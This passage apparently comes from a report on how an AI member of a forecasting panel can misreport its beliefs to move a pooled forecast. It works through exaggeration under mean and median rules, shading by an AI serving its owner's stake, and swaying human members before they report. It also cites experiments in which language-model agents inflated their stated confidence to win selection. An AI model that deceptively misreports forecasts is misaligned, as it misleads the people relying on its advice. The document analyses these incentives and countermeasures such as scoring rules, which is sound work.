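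With more than two outcomes, exaggeration can leave every member worse off. In an example from Chambers and colleagues, one person gives three outcomes probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 percent, and another gives them 0, 50 and 50. Honest reports average 25, 50 and 25. But each person has a reason to move weight from the outcome they both consider possible to the one the other rules out. In equilibrium, the first reports 67, 33 and 0, and the second reports 0, 33 and 67. These reports average a third for each outcome, which both people like less than the honest average.

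### Why the AI wins on this panel

The AI gets exactly the forecast it believes in because of where its belief ranks in the group, not because it is better informed. The two members above it report 100, which on its own puts the mean at 22.2. The AI can add up to 11.1 points, so it can choose any mean from 22.2 to 33.3, which includes its belief of 30. In general, a member of a group of n with m colleagues above it gets the forecast it believes in if its belief is between m/n and (m + 1)/n. The human at 29 is only one point below the AI but can't get her forecast, because she has three colleagues above her, and if all three reported 100 the mean would be 33.3 even if she reported 0.

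With the same eight humans, the group's mean forecast equals the AI's belief if that belief is anywhere from 29 to 33.3. If the AI believed 20, the human who believes 29 would report 61 and bring the mean to 29. If the AI believed 40, six members would report 0 and three would report 100, so the mean would be 33.3, which matches nobody's belief.

When everyone exaggerates, this panel's forecast rises because the low forecasters have little room to lower their reports. The human at 10 can lower her report by only 10 points, while the human at 41 can raise his by 59. If two people believe 20 and 40, they report 0 and 80, and the mean is 40, the belief closer to the middle of the scale. The effect is strongest for rare events. If nobody on the nine-member panel forecasting the dam's failure believes more than 11.1 percent, the most alarmed member reports nine times her belief, the others report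 0, and the mean equals her belief.

Li and colleagues' result about extreme reports covers only members with different beliefs, so it doesn't cover copies of the AI that share a belief. If three copies that believe 30 join the eight humans, the mean is still 30 as long as the copies' reports add up to 130. They could report 43, 43 and 44, or 0, 30 and 100, so the committee could learn almost nothing about the copies' beliefs by comparing their reports.

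### When members can't see one another's beliefs

The analysis so far assumes that members know one another's beliefs, which is hard to expect of a real committee. Li and colleagues point out that members can sometimes reach the equilibrium without this knowledge by taking turns, each choosing its best report given the others' latest ones.

Suppose the port panel starts from honest reports, with the humans revising in ascending order of belief and the AI going last. By the end of the third round, the mean is 30. But the human at 29 and the AI at 30 still disagree by one point, so they keep adjusting their reports for another seven rounds. Each round, she lowers hers by up to nine points and the AI raises its own by the same amount, until her report has fallen from 61 to 0 and the AI's has risen from 9 to 70.

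A panel that reports only once, in secret, can do much worse. Li and colleagues show that each member's best report then follows the same formula that gave the lone AI its 84, except that the member uses the average they expect the others to report instead of the actual average. If the result is below 0 or above 100, the member reports 0 or 100, whichever is closer. With nine equally weighted members, each one-point increase in a member's belief adds nine points to their report.

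In their worked case, members think the others' beliefs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each member therefore expects the others to average 50 and tries to correct for it. On a nine-member panel, anyone who believes less than 44.4 reports 0 and anyone who believes more than 55.6 reports 100. Everybody on the port panel believes 41 or less, so all nine would report 0 and the forecast would be 0.

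Members of a real panel would usually have a better idea of what their colleagues think. If each one thought the others were equally likely to hold any of the nine beliefs actually on the panel, the same formula would give a mean of 28.7, close to the 30 they would reach with full knowledge. Secrecy therefore distorts the mean most when members badly misjudge what the others believe.

### Disagreement as evidence

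Chambers and colleagues describe their members' beliefs as "stubborn" because the members don't change their minds even though they know the others disagree. This is odd behavior for forecasters. A human who believes the answer is 10 and learns that an AI with a good record believes it is 30 ought to wonder what information the AI has.

Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, study members who do respect one another's evidence. Each member sees one piece of it, and all agree that the right answer is the average of the pieces. What divides them is a publicly known bias, the amount by which each would like the forecast to be above or below the right answer. Ignoring the limits of the scale, a member's best misreport is

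n × (her bias) + (the total amount by which she expects the others to under-report)

The first term is exaggeration and the second is counter-exaggeration, which cancels out the misreports she expects from everyone else. If nobody has a bias, the formula holds when everyone reports honestly. So having different evidence isn't enough to make members exaggerate under the mean rule. They must also have a stake in the forecast or believe their own evidence deserves more weight than an equal average gives it. An AI that considered the humans' forecasts as informative as its own evidence would have no reason to report 84.

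Even small opposing biases lead to exaggeration that grows without limit. Suppose one of nine members wants the forecast to be two points too high, another wants it two points too low, and the rest are honest. The first overstates her belief by 18 points. The second understates his by 36, which is 18 for his own bias and 18 to cancel hers. She then needs 54, he needs 72, and so on. No pair of numbers satisfies both of them, so only the ends of the scale can limit the exaggeration. For a forecast with no natural maximum, such as the number of days the port will close, the committee would have to set one.

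Members whose reports hit the same end of the scale look identical to the committee, even if their evidence differs. Rausser and colleagues find that in the equilibrium, every member except at most one has some chance of hitting a limit. For a class of these games, they also find that setting the limits inside the range of the honest evidence makes members worse off on average, while setting them further out makes no difference. A tight cap may still be worthwhile against a single AI among honest humans, but it doesn't solve the problem when everyone exaggerates.

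### What people do in experiments

Puppe and Rollmann tested whether people behave this way, using 120 participants in Karlsruhe. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant had an assigned ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. Half the groups used the mean of their members' votes, and the others used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added up to 100. For each set of ideals, group members voted five times without knowing one another's ideals and three times knowing them.

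Under the mean, few votes were honest. When participants didn't know the others' ideals, the honest share fell from 21 percent in the first period to 2 percent in the fifth. Over the whole experiment, 36 percent of votes exactly matched the most obvious equilibrium, and 49 percent matched or came close. Fewer votes matched when the equilibrium was hard to work out. With one set of ideals, the equilibrium required two of the five participants to vote for the extreme farther from their ideal, and only 11 percent of votes matched it.

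Most votes under the scaled median were also dishonest, with only 19 percent honest. But 60 percent were best responses to honest votes by everyone else. A dishonest vote can be a best response because someone far from the middle can often misreport without changing the result. In two of the four sets of ideals, one participant could have gained by misreporting, but nobody found the way to do it. Participants also earned more under the median, 39.3 points per round against 33.3. A committee might therefore get a better forecast from a median and still be unable to trust the individual reports.

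#### Trimming again

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) argue in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, a University of Cyprus working paper, that trimming mostly fails to discourage exaggeration. Nash equilibrium is of little use for predicting reports under a trimmed mean, because if everyone reports the same number, whatever it is, no single member can change the result. They therefore look for reports that no group of members could improve on by acting together. In such an equilibrium, at most one member reports anything other than 0 or 100, unless the trimming leaves only the median.

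Applying their formula to the port panel gives the following aggregates.

| Dropped at each end | Everyone honest | Everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 30 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 29 |
| 2 | 23.6 | 29 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 29 |
| 4 (the median) | 24.0 | 24 |

With light trimming, the human at 29 wins instead of the AI, and the forecast changes by one point. Only the full median brings the forecast back to 24.

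Louis and colleagues tested the theory on 135 students in groups of five, with 45 students under each rule. In each of about 80 rounds, every student received a different ideal number from 1 to 100 and lost one point for each unit between that number and the group's result. They had a little over 20 seconds to vote and could watch the others' votes change on the screen. The experiment suits the theory unusually well because the students knew one another's ideals and had no reason to learn from disagreement, since the experimenters had assigned the ideals.

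| Average distance in points | Mean | Highest and lowest dropped | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result from the predicted equilibrium | 4.6 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Result from the honest outcome | 8.5 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| Vote from the voter's own ideal | 20.3 | 19.5 | 12.5 |

Most votes under the first two rules were at an extreme, and the small difference in honesty between those rules could easily be due to chance. Under the median, the student in the middle voted within 2.8 points of their ideal on average. The other students often voted further from theirs, but their votes rarely affected the result. The researchers picked sets of ideals for which the rules should give different results, so the gaps between the rules would probably be smaller in an ordinary group. The journal version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), keeps the conclusion that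 people still exaggerate under all but the heaviest trimming.

#### Judges with reputations

Students who vote anonymously risk nothing by reporting 100, unlike most experts. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) studies 29,383 scores from international freeski halfpipe competitions, where judges rate each run out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the mean of five judges' scores. Since then, six or seven judges have scored each run, and the organisers drop the highest and lowest scores.

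When scores were combined with a plain mean, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.365 points more than the other judges gave the same run. With trimming, the difference fell to 0.125 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall itself isn't statistically significant in the full data, so it's only weak evidence that trimming made the judges more honest.

Even under the plain mean, judges favoured compatriots by less than half a point on average, though a judge who cared only about helping a compatriot would have given 100. Judges' names and scores are public, a head judge watches for large gaps, and Krumer and colleagues suggest that a judge who wants to seem unbiased has a reason to score close to the others. Human experts who sign their forecasts would probably also exaggerate far less than the students did. An AI may not be held back in the same way, especially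 if its owner expects nobody to check.

### One strategic AI or nine strategic members

If the AI on the port panel believes 30, it makes no difference whether the human experts exaggerate to counter it or report honestly, since the mean is 30 either way. With other aims, the results differ.

| Aggregate the AI wants | Only the AI exaggerates | Everyone exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or less | 20.7 (20.0 is out of reach) | 29.0 |
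| 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 40 or more | 31.8 | 33.3 |

When the humans exaggerate too, the AI's aims can change the forecast by only 4.3 points instead of 11.1. But the humans limit the AI's influence by adding a larger distortion of their own, so every figure in the last column is at least as far from the honest forecast of 24.0 as the figure beside it.

Human experts can counter the AI's exaggeration more effectively by exaggerating too when their beliefs are spread around 50. Suppose the humans believe 30, 36, 42, 48, 52, 58, 64 and 70, and the AI believes 60. If everyone reports honestly, the mean is 51.1. If only the AI exaggerates, it reports 100 and the mean rises to 55.6. If everyone exaggerates, the mean is 52, which matches one human's belief and is much closer to the honest figure. The humans on each side of 50 have about the same room to exaggerate, so their misreports largely cancel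 out.

A single human who exaggerates in the opposite direction may not change the group forecast. If the port panel's most sceptical member lowers her report from 10 to 0, an AI that sees the change can raise its own from 84 to 94 and keep the mean at 30. If the member at 12 also reports 0, the AI would have to report 106 to compensate. Reports can't exceed 100, so the mean falls, but only to 29.3.

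Most real panels would probably fall somewhere in between, with cautious humans and an AI that isn't. Suppose each human on the port panel will report a number at most ten points from their belief, while the AI can report anything. In equilibrium, the AI reports 100 and the mean is 29. The humans' mild exaggeration has about the same effect as reporting 0 and 100 would have, and the forecast is still five points above the honest one.

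If only the AI exaggerates, the committee still has the eight humans' real beliefs, so once it distrusts the AI's report of 84, it can drop that report and get 23.3. If everyone exaggerates, dropping the AI's report of 70 leaves six reports of 0 and two of 100. Their mean is 25, which looks reasonable, but very different sets of beliefs could have produced the same eight reports.

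## Whether paying for accuracy keeps reports honest

The members of the port panel faced no penalty for exaggerating, because nobody compared their reports with what happened. A committee can change this by paying each member for the accuracy of its own report once the outcome is known. With the right kind of payment, a member that cares only about being paid does best by reporting what it believes. A member that also has a stake in the forecast will weigh the payment against that stake, and how honestly it reports depends heavily on the pooling rule.

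### How a score makes honesty pay

The most familiar payment rule is the Brier score, which dates from weather forecasting in 1950. It equals 1 − (r − y)², where r is the report written as a number from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that believes the port has a 30 percent chance of closing and reports 30 percent earns 0.51 if the port closes and 0.91 if it stays open, so it expects to earn 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79 on average. If it reports 84 percent, the number that brought the panel's mean to 30 percent, it expects to earn only 0.50.

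As Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, the expected loss is again the square of the distance between report and belief, so small misreports reduce the expected payment very little. Here the loss is 0.54² = 0.29. A payment rule is called a proper scoring rule if its expected value is highest when the report equals the belief.

Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the committee charged members for the plain distance between report and outcome, an AI that believed the chance was 30% would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 30% and only 0.30 by reporting 0%. For a quantity such as the number of days the port stays closed, though, plain distance rewards an honest median estimate, while squared distance rewards an honest average.

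The infinitely many proper scoring rules don't all rank forecasters alike. If the true chance is 70 percent, a report of 51 percent does better on average than a report of 90 percent under the Brier score, but worse under the spherical score, which is also proper. Neyman adds that proper rules differ in how much effort they encourage. An AI that ran one quick search and an AI that ran fifty could both report honestly, but the committee would much prefer the forecast based on fifty searches.

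### Adding a stake

Suppose the AI now belongs to the port's operator, which wants a low forecast. The committee pays the AI s times its Brier score. The operator gains b for each unit the aggregate forecast falls, where one unit is the whole scale from 0 to 100 percent.

Under the mean rule with n members, lowering the report by d lowers the aggregate by d/n. The AI gains b × d/n from this and loses s × d² in expected score. The net gain is largest when d = b/(2sn), so the best report is

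r = belief − b / (2sn)

or belief + b/(2sn) if the AI wants a high forecast, with the result kept between 0 and 1. With b = 0.3, s = 1 and nine members, the AI shades by 0.3/18, or 1.7 points. It reports 28.3, and the mean falls by 0.2 points.

Under the median, suppose the AI knows the eight human reports, the middle two of which are 20 and 24. If it honestly reports 30, the median is 24. Lowering its report to 24 reduces its score and leaves the median unchanged. Lowering it to 20 moves the median by four points, which is worth 0.04b to the AI, and reduces its score by 0.10² × s = 0.01s. The AI therefore gains overall by reporting 20 instead of 30 once b exceeds 0.25s. A report between 20 and 24 is never better than both 20 and 30. With b = 0.3 and s = 1, the AI reports 20 and the median drops by four points, about twenty times as far as the mean.

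| Stake b, with s = 1 | Report under the mean | Fall in the mean (points) | Report under the median | Fall in the median (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29.4 | 0.06 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 28.7 | 0.15 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 28.3 | 0.19 | 20 | 4 |
| 1.00 | 24.4 | 0.62 | 20 | 4 |
| 5.40 | 0 | 3.33 | 20 | 4 |

So scoring reports and taking their median keeps an adviser honest when its stake is small but fails all at once when the stake is large enough, while scoring them and taking the mean allows a little shading at every stake. The mean avoids the sudden failure, which is an argument for it that doesn't arise when reports aren't scored. An insurer's AI that wants a high forecast already did best by reporting honestly under the median, but under the mean it would report 31.7.

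The median does worst when the AI's belief lies between the two middle human forecasts, because the AI's report is then the group forecast and even a small misreport moves it. On the split panel, with four humans at 10 and four at 60, an AI with b = 0.3 would lower its report by b/(2s), or 15 points, and the group forecast would fall from 30 to 15.

#### When the AI can't see the other reports

The sharp threshold depends on the AI knowing exactly where the middle of the panel is. Suppose it knows only that the two middle human forecasts are four points apart, and thinks the lower one is equally likely to be anywhere from 16 to 36. Any report between 20 and 36 then has a one-in-five chance of falling between them, so lowering the report by one point lowers the expected median by a fifth of a point. The best report becomes 30 − 100 × 0.2b/(2s), which is 27 for b = 0.3. This lowers the expected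 median by 0.6 points instead of 4.

Uncertainty therefore narrows the gap between the rules from a factor of twenty to a factor of about three. It also removes the range of small stakes in which the AI was perfectly honest, because even slight shading now has some chance of working. A committee that uses the median should probably still keep the human reports out of the AI's prompt, unless it is confident that the stake is small.

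#### Two ways to pay for the wrong thing

The Brier score is a weak deterrent to misreporting when forecasts are combined with the log pool. An AI that believes 99 percent and reports 99.99 loses only about 0.0001 in expected Brier score, but on the port panel it moves the log pool from 34.6 to 46.9 percent. A stake in the group forecast with less than a thousandth of the score's weight would be enough to make the misreport worthwhile. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, the same misreport would lower the AI's expected score by about 0.036, several hundred times as much.

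The other mistake is to reward the AI for the accuracy of the aggregate, which creates the conviction motive and leads it to report 84 again. Scoring the AI's own report largely counteracts that motive. If the AI gives equal weight to the accuracy of its own report and that of the aggregate, its best report when the aggregate is the mean is 30.7, because the shading shrinks from 54 points to 54/82, or about 0.7.

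#### What the score would have to cost

To offset a financial stake, the accuracy score must pay money. If lowering the forecast by one point is worth $10,000 to the operator, then b, the value of a 100-point change, is $1 million. The mean moves by b/(2sn²), so keeping the shift below one point requires paying one member up to about $617,000 for one question. No plausible accuracy payment could have outweighed Deutsche Bank's stake in LIBOR. Paying for accuracy is best suited to panels whose members have little stake in the result.

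### When the forecast decides something

An adviser's stake often depends on the group's decision rather than on each point of the forecast. Suppose the committee uses the mean forecast and buys strike insurance if it is 25 percent or more. If the insurer's AI honestly reports 30 percent, the mean is 24.0 percent and the committee doesn't buy. A report of 39 percent raises the mean to 25.0 percent and makes the sale, but lowers the AI's expected score by 0.09² = 0.0081. If a perfect score pays $1,000, the misreport is worthwhile when the profit from the sale exceeds $8.10.

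Zhou and colleagues prove that, in general, a misreport of size d that wins a fixed benefit is profitable whenever the benefit exceeds s × d². Raising s doesn't solve the problem, because some honest forecasts will always be close enough to the cutoff for a smaller misreport to be profitable. If the honest mean had been 24.9, the AI would have needed to shade its report by 0.9 points, and eight cents of profit would have covered the cost.

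Their experiment with six language-model agents measured how strongly this incentive works. The agents, running on two small Qwen models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each proposed sources for a web search, and the coordinator accepted the two proposals with the highest stated confidence. Across 200 queries, the researchers froze each agent's proposal, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for a final confidence under different payoffs. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, their stated confidence was 0.218 higher on the 0-to-1 scale than when they were asked again neutrally. Of the agents that started below the cutoff for selection, 95.8 percent raised their stated confidence enough to cross it. Adding a Brier score to the payoff cut the increase to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed the cutoff.

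The Brier score kept more agents honest than the payoffs alone would explain. Selection was worth 1 in this experiment and the Brier score was worth at most 1, so agents would have gained from almost any jump over the cutoff. Half of them still held back, either because they didn't work this out or because the mention of accuracy was enough to restrain them. In a second test, agents could call a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report, and 75.3 percent crossed the cutoff under the same Brier score. That prompt also showed them their rivals' reports, so the tool may not be the only cause, but the result suggests that agents better at arithmetic will be less honest under a score that is too weak.

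#### Deducting the benefit

The committee can cancel the adviser's stake in the decision instead of outbidding it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and hire a banquet hall otherwise. Her weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she hires it. The mayor pays him a proper score minus whatever he gains from her decision. The deduction and the kickback cancel out, leaving only the score, so he does best by being honest. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form.

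The mayor doesn't have to reveal her cutoff in advance, since she can promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from her decision. If she hid the cutoff and paid an ordinary score, misreporting would be less attractive, but a forecaster with a good guess about the cutoff would still skew his report. Getting him to take part is harder, because he may prefer to say nothing and hope she chooses the hall. To prevent that, she may have to pay him as much as the decision is worth to him. Boutilier concludes that a decision-maker should look for experts whose interests in the decision are small or close to her own.

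Zhou and colleagues tested this compensated score on their agents, along with their own audited version. The audited version also penalizes an accepted agent by the value its rivals could have contributed in its place, and rewards it when a check finds its contribution useful. The agents had the payoff tool in all three conditions below. "Belief" means the confidence an agent stated before the experimenters mentioned any payoff.

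| | Brier score only | Compensated score | Audited mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between report and belief (points) | 32.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection as honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |

Both schemes removed nearly all the shading, and the simpler one did slightly better on most measures. But the audited mechanism is more robust to mistakes, because a misreport that changes the selection lowers an agent's payoff by about twice as much, 0.65 compared with 0.34. When the researchers had software choose the reports and added errors to its payoff estimates, the selection changed in 11.2 percent of cases under the audited mechanism and 18.6 percent under the compensated score.

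Making the agents' beliefs more accurate did not remove their incentive to misreport them. Refining their estimates together cut the average squared error of the agents' beliefs from 0.414 to 0.198. But software that maximised each agent's payoff under the plain Brier score then reported numbers 22 points away from the improved beliefs.

#### Knowing the size of the stake

Both schemes require the committee to know what the agent stands to gain. In the same software simulations, exact knowledge produced the honest selection every time. When the assumed benefit was off by 5 percent, the honest selection occurred in about 15 percent of cases under the compensated score and 46.5 percent under the audited mechanism. Zhou and colleagues cover only benefits that the platform provides, such as exposure. They exclude outside benefits, such as an insurer's profit on a policy, which the insurer has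 reason to understate.

This is less discouraging for a forecasting panel for two reasons. First, the fragility comes from the cutoff. If the stake varies smoothly with the mean, a 5 percent error on b = 0.3 leaves 0.015 uncancelled, and the AI shades its report by less than a tenth of a point. Second, the harm is limited even with a cutoff. Boutilier shows that if the decision-maker knows each possible gain to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. With a Brier score of weight 1 and δ = 0.01, the expert may still misreport by up to 14 points, but has reason to do so only near the cutoff, where the decision-maker should be almost indifferent between her options. A committee that carefully chose a cutoff of 25 percent loses little by buying insurance at 24 percent.

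### Contests with one winner

Most forecasters aren't paid according to their Brier score. They compete for a prize or a place on a leaderboard, which changes what they should report. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters put the chance of an event at 80 and 90 percent. If both report honestly, the one at 80 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she instead reports more than 90, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80 percent chance. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball results, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

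Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that contestants can gain by misreporting their beliefs even over many questions, contrary to what many organisers assume. Weak contestants exaggerate because a more variable score gives them some chance of winning, while a clear leader hedges by making her forecasts less extreme. For example, a forecaster might know that each event has a 90 percent chance while all her rivals say 50. If she honestly reports 90 throughout, she beats them as long as more than 70 percent of the events happen. If she reports 70, she needs only more than 60 percent. Hedging lowers her expected score but makes her more likely to win, however many events there are. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be nearly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure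 enough about the other's reports.

A committee may pick its AI from the top of a leaderboard. If the developer tuned that system to win, its reports may be too extreme or too cautious for reasons unrelated to the committee's question.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly best in every case, so they use a lottery instead. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser then adds 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's Brier score and the average score of the others. On the port panel, an honest AI would expect an 11.3 percent chance of winning, and one that reported 84 would expect 8.0 percent. A single lottery gives good forecasters only a slightly better chance than bad ones. If the organiser runs a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most, the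 best forecaster will almost surely win over a long series of independent questions.

The lottery is a weak defence against an outside stake because it spreads one prize across the whole panel. A prize worth V gives each member's score a weight of V/n, so when the group forecast is the mean of the reports, the AI shades its report by b/(2V). With V = 1 and b = 0.3, it reports 15 instead of 28.3.

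### Letting models bet on their forecasts

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, combine payment and pooling in one scheme for language models. Each model submits a prediction and a wager, and the wagers serve as weights in the average. A model that wagers w receives

w × (its score − a baseline computed from the other models − c × w)

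where c is a constant that discourages large bets. The model can't affect the baseline, so an honest prediction is best whatever it wagers and whatever the others do. Its best wager is its expected lead over the baseline divided by 2c, or nothing if it expects to do worse. Models that know more about a question should therefore get more weight on it, without anyone inspecting their private information.

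The wagers did identify the informed model. In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered questions about research papers, and only one copy, chosen at random each time, saw the relevant abstract. A plain average was right 67 percent of the time, and the wager-weighted average was right 87 percent of the time. But Luo and colleagues froze the models' predictions and trained only a small add-on network to choose the wagers, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would misreport under the scheme.

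The honesty proof also assumes that a model's only incentive is the payout. If a model also has a stake of b in the average, its best prediction differs from its belief by b/(2W), where W is the sum of all the wagers. In another of the tests, four models wagered a mean total of about 0.26 per question. With that total, b = 0.3 would be enough to move a model's prediction on a yes-or-no question from its belief of 30 percent down to 0. A model with a stake could also bet more than its knowledge justifies to increase its weight in the average.

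### What counts as payment for an AI

An AI system has no bank account, so the committee has to ask what the system's score changes. The simplest case is paying the system's owner according to the score. The owner can weigh the money against its other interests and instruct the system accordingly, and the analysis above applies to the owner and system together.

A developer can also use the score as a training reward, making the model more likely to produce the kinds of reports that scored well. This can make honest reporting a habit, but only to the extent that the reward depends on nothing else. If users' approval also counts and users like confident answers, approval plays the role of b. After training, a promised score is only text in a prompt. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment responded to such text, but nobody has shown that they would still do so if an owner gave them a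 conflicting instruction.

Continued use is another possible reward. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) studies a forecaster who cares only about being hired. An employer who could see his private evidence would look at its consistency as well as its accuracy, but a forecaster who controls his own reports can fake consistency. The best test without a lottery is to ask for one prediction and hire him only if it comes true. The employer should ask early enough that a good forecaster still knows more than a bad one. The forecaster will then honestly name the more likely outcome, but the test doesn't reveal his probability. An AI that sees a 30% chance of the port closing and one that sees a 5% chance would both predict that it stays open. The threat of dismissal also stops working when the developer is about to replace the model anyway, as reputation did in the last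 round of *The Confidence Game*.

The cheapest way to reward accuracy is to give accurate members more weight in later group forecasts. This is also the least suitable reward for a member with a stake in the forecast, because it attracts those who want to influence forecasts.

### Late answers and forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known. If the port question resolved in ten years and the AI's owner discounted future money by 10 percent a year, the payment for accuracy would be worth about 39 percent of its face value to the owner. Shading under the mean would then rise from 1.7 points to 4.3. The committee could raise the payment to compensate, if the owner trusts the committee to still exist and pay.

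Checking only some outcomes is easier to handle. Zhou and colleagues audit each report with a fixed probability and divide the payment by that probability, which leaves its expected value unchanged. But with a one-in-ten chance of an audit, payments varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full checking, and nobody was audited in more than half the rounds. An owner that dislikes risk might not accept these terms.

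The proof that a proper score rewards honesty also assumes that the report doesn't affect the event. Suppose the committee will hire a mediator if the mean reaches 25, and the AI believes that the chance of a closure is 30 percent without a mediator and 10 percent with one. If the AI honestly reports 30, the mean is 24.0, the committee doesn't hire a mediator, and the AI expects a Brier score of 0.79. If it reports 39, the committee hires the mediator, and the AI expects a score of 0.83. Its report is then 29 points too high, but the outcome is so much more predictable that the AI gains by misreporting even if it has no stake in the port.

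In this example the lie may prevent a strike. The same incentive would favour a decision that made a strike nearly certain, since the adviser scores better when the outcome is more predictable, whichever outcome that is. Boutilier's compensation doesn't help, because it assumes that the decision doesn't affect the probabilities.

The committee could instead ask for two forecasts, one with a mediator and one without, but it will only observe the outcome of the option it chooses. An AI could steer the committee away from the other option with an absurd forecast, and that forecast would never be scored. The committee could restore the incentive to be honest about both options by occasionally choosing at random and paying more for accuracy when the rarely chosen option comes up. But it would then sometimes have to take the decision it thinks is worse, and few committees facing a strike would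 agree to that.

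## Influence before the reports are counted

Pooling rules and accuracy payments deal with reports that members have already submitted, but an AI can also influence members before they report. If the humans on the port panel see the AI's forecast before they form theirs, a false number can change what they believe, and they will then honestly report the changed belief.

### A fraction of the way to the AI

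Suppose each human starts with a forecast h, sees the AI's number a, and moves a fraction w of the distance towards it:

human's report = (1 − w) × h + w × a

With w = 0.2, a human who starts at 24 and sees an AI forecast of 84 will report 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 84 = 36. The next table uses the same w for all eight humans.

| Rule | AI reports 84, humans never see it | Humans see an honest 30 | Humans see 84 |
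|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | 30.0 | 25.2 | 40.8 |
| Log pool | 27.6 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 25.1 | 24.9 | 36.9 |
| Median rule | 24.0 | 25.2 | 36.0 |
| Median of the eight humans only | 22.0 | 23.6 | 34.4 |

In the last row, the committee leaves out the AI's report. Showing the humans 84 instead of 30 still raises the forecast by 10.8 points, a fifth of the AI's 54-point exaggeration.

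The median's guarantee fails once the human reports depend on the AI's, and no other rule can restore it using only the final reports. Eight people who had never seen an AI forecast could honestly report the same numbers as the influenced panel (24.8, 26.4, 28.8 and so on up to 49.6), so any such rule must give both panels the same forecast. To tell the panels apart, the committee needs other information, such as what the humans believed before they saw the AI's forecast.

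As w rises, an AI with a stake gains reach quickly. Under the median, its reach grows from 4 points to 23.2 at w = 0.2 and 42.4 at w = 0.4. An AI with the conviction motive needs to exaggerate less. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, work out what an adviser should recommend to someone who will move only part of the way. To bring a person from h to b, the adviser reports

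b + ((1 − w) / w) × (b − h)

This has the same form as the formula for shifting a mean. To bring the median to 30, the AI has to move the human at 24 up to 30. That takes a report of 54 at w = 0.2 but only 39 at w = 0.4, so the misreport stands out less when the humans trust the AI more.

Influence also makes payment for accuracy less effective. With w = 0.2, each one-point change in the AI's report moves the mean by 0.29 points instead of 0.11. With b = 0.3 and s = 1, the port operator's AI would now shade its report by 4.3 points, up from 1.7.

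### How far people move

Psychologists measure w by asking a person for an estimate, showing her some advice and asking again. They call w the weight of advice, and it is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely.

Liu and Sinchaisri measured this influence in a forecasting game with 69 participants in a university course. The participants played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The researchers wrote the advice in advance and labelled it as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert.

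| Labelled source | Weight fitted to all rounds together | Average of participants' own weights |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The figures don't show whether people prefer advice from an AI or a human, because the two columns rank the sources differently, the margins of error are wide, and each source came with different tasks. The gap between the columns suggests that participants moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their own number, since the first column gives those rounds more weight. A committee may therefore be wrong to expect its members to discount an extreme forecast. But participants had some reason to listen, since their average error in these rounds, including some with two AI forecasts, fell from 69.4 to 45.6 after they saw the advice.

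Professional training doesn't obviously lower w. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Pálfi and colleagues in which general practitioners gave an AI's cancer-risk estimates an average weight of about 0.54. This is close to the students' figures, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to isolate the effect of expertise.

The effect of the AI's stated confidence is also unclear. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers prompted the assistant to be overconfident. The experiment did not establish why. People may have discounted the overconfidence, or adopted it and still gained from the rest of the advice.

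People's ratings of how persuasive an AI is are a poor guide to how much it will influence them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made much the same decisions about donating money whether they had talked to an AI, a human or nobody. Donating depends on values as well as facts, so forecasts may be easier to shift. A committee can measure its own w by comparing its members' numbers before and after they see the advice.

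The measured weights range from about 0.4 to 0.65, at least twice the 0.2 in the port example. At w = 0.4, an AI report of 84 would bring the median to 48. Experts who sign their forecasts and know the port well would probably move less than students working from a short task description. But these weights come from people who had already committed to their own number. Someone who sees the AI's forecast first has no such number and might be influenced more, which this method can't measure.

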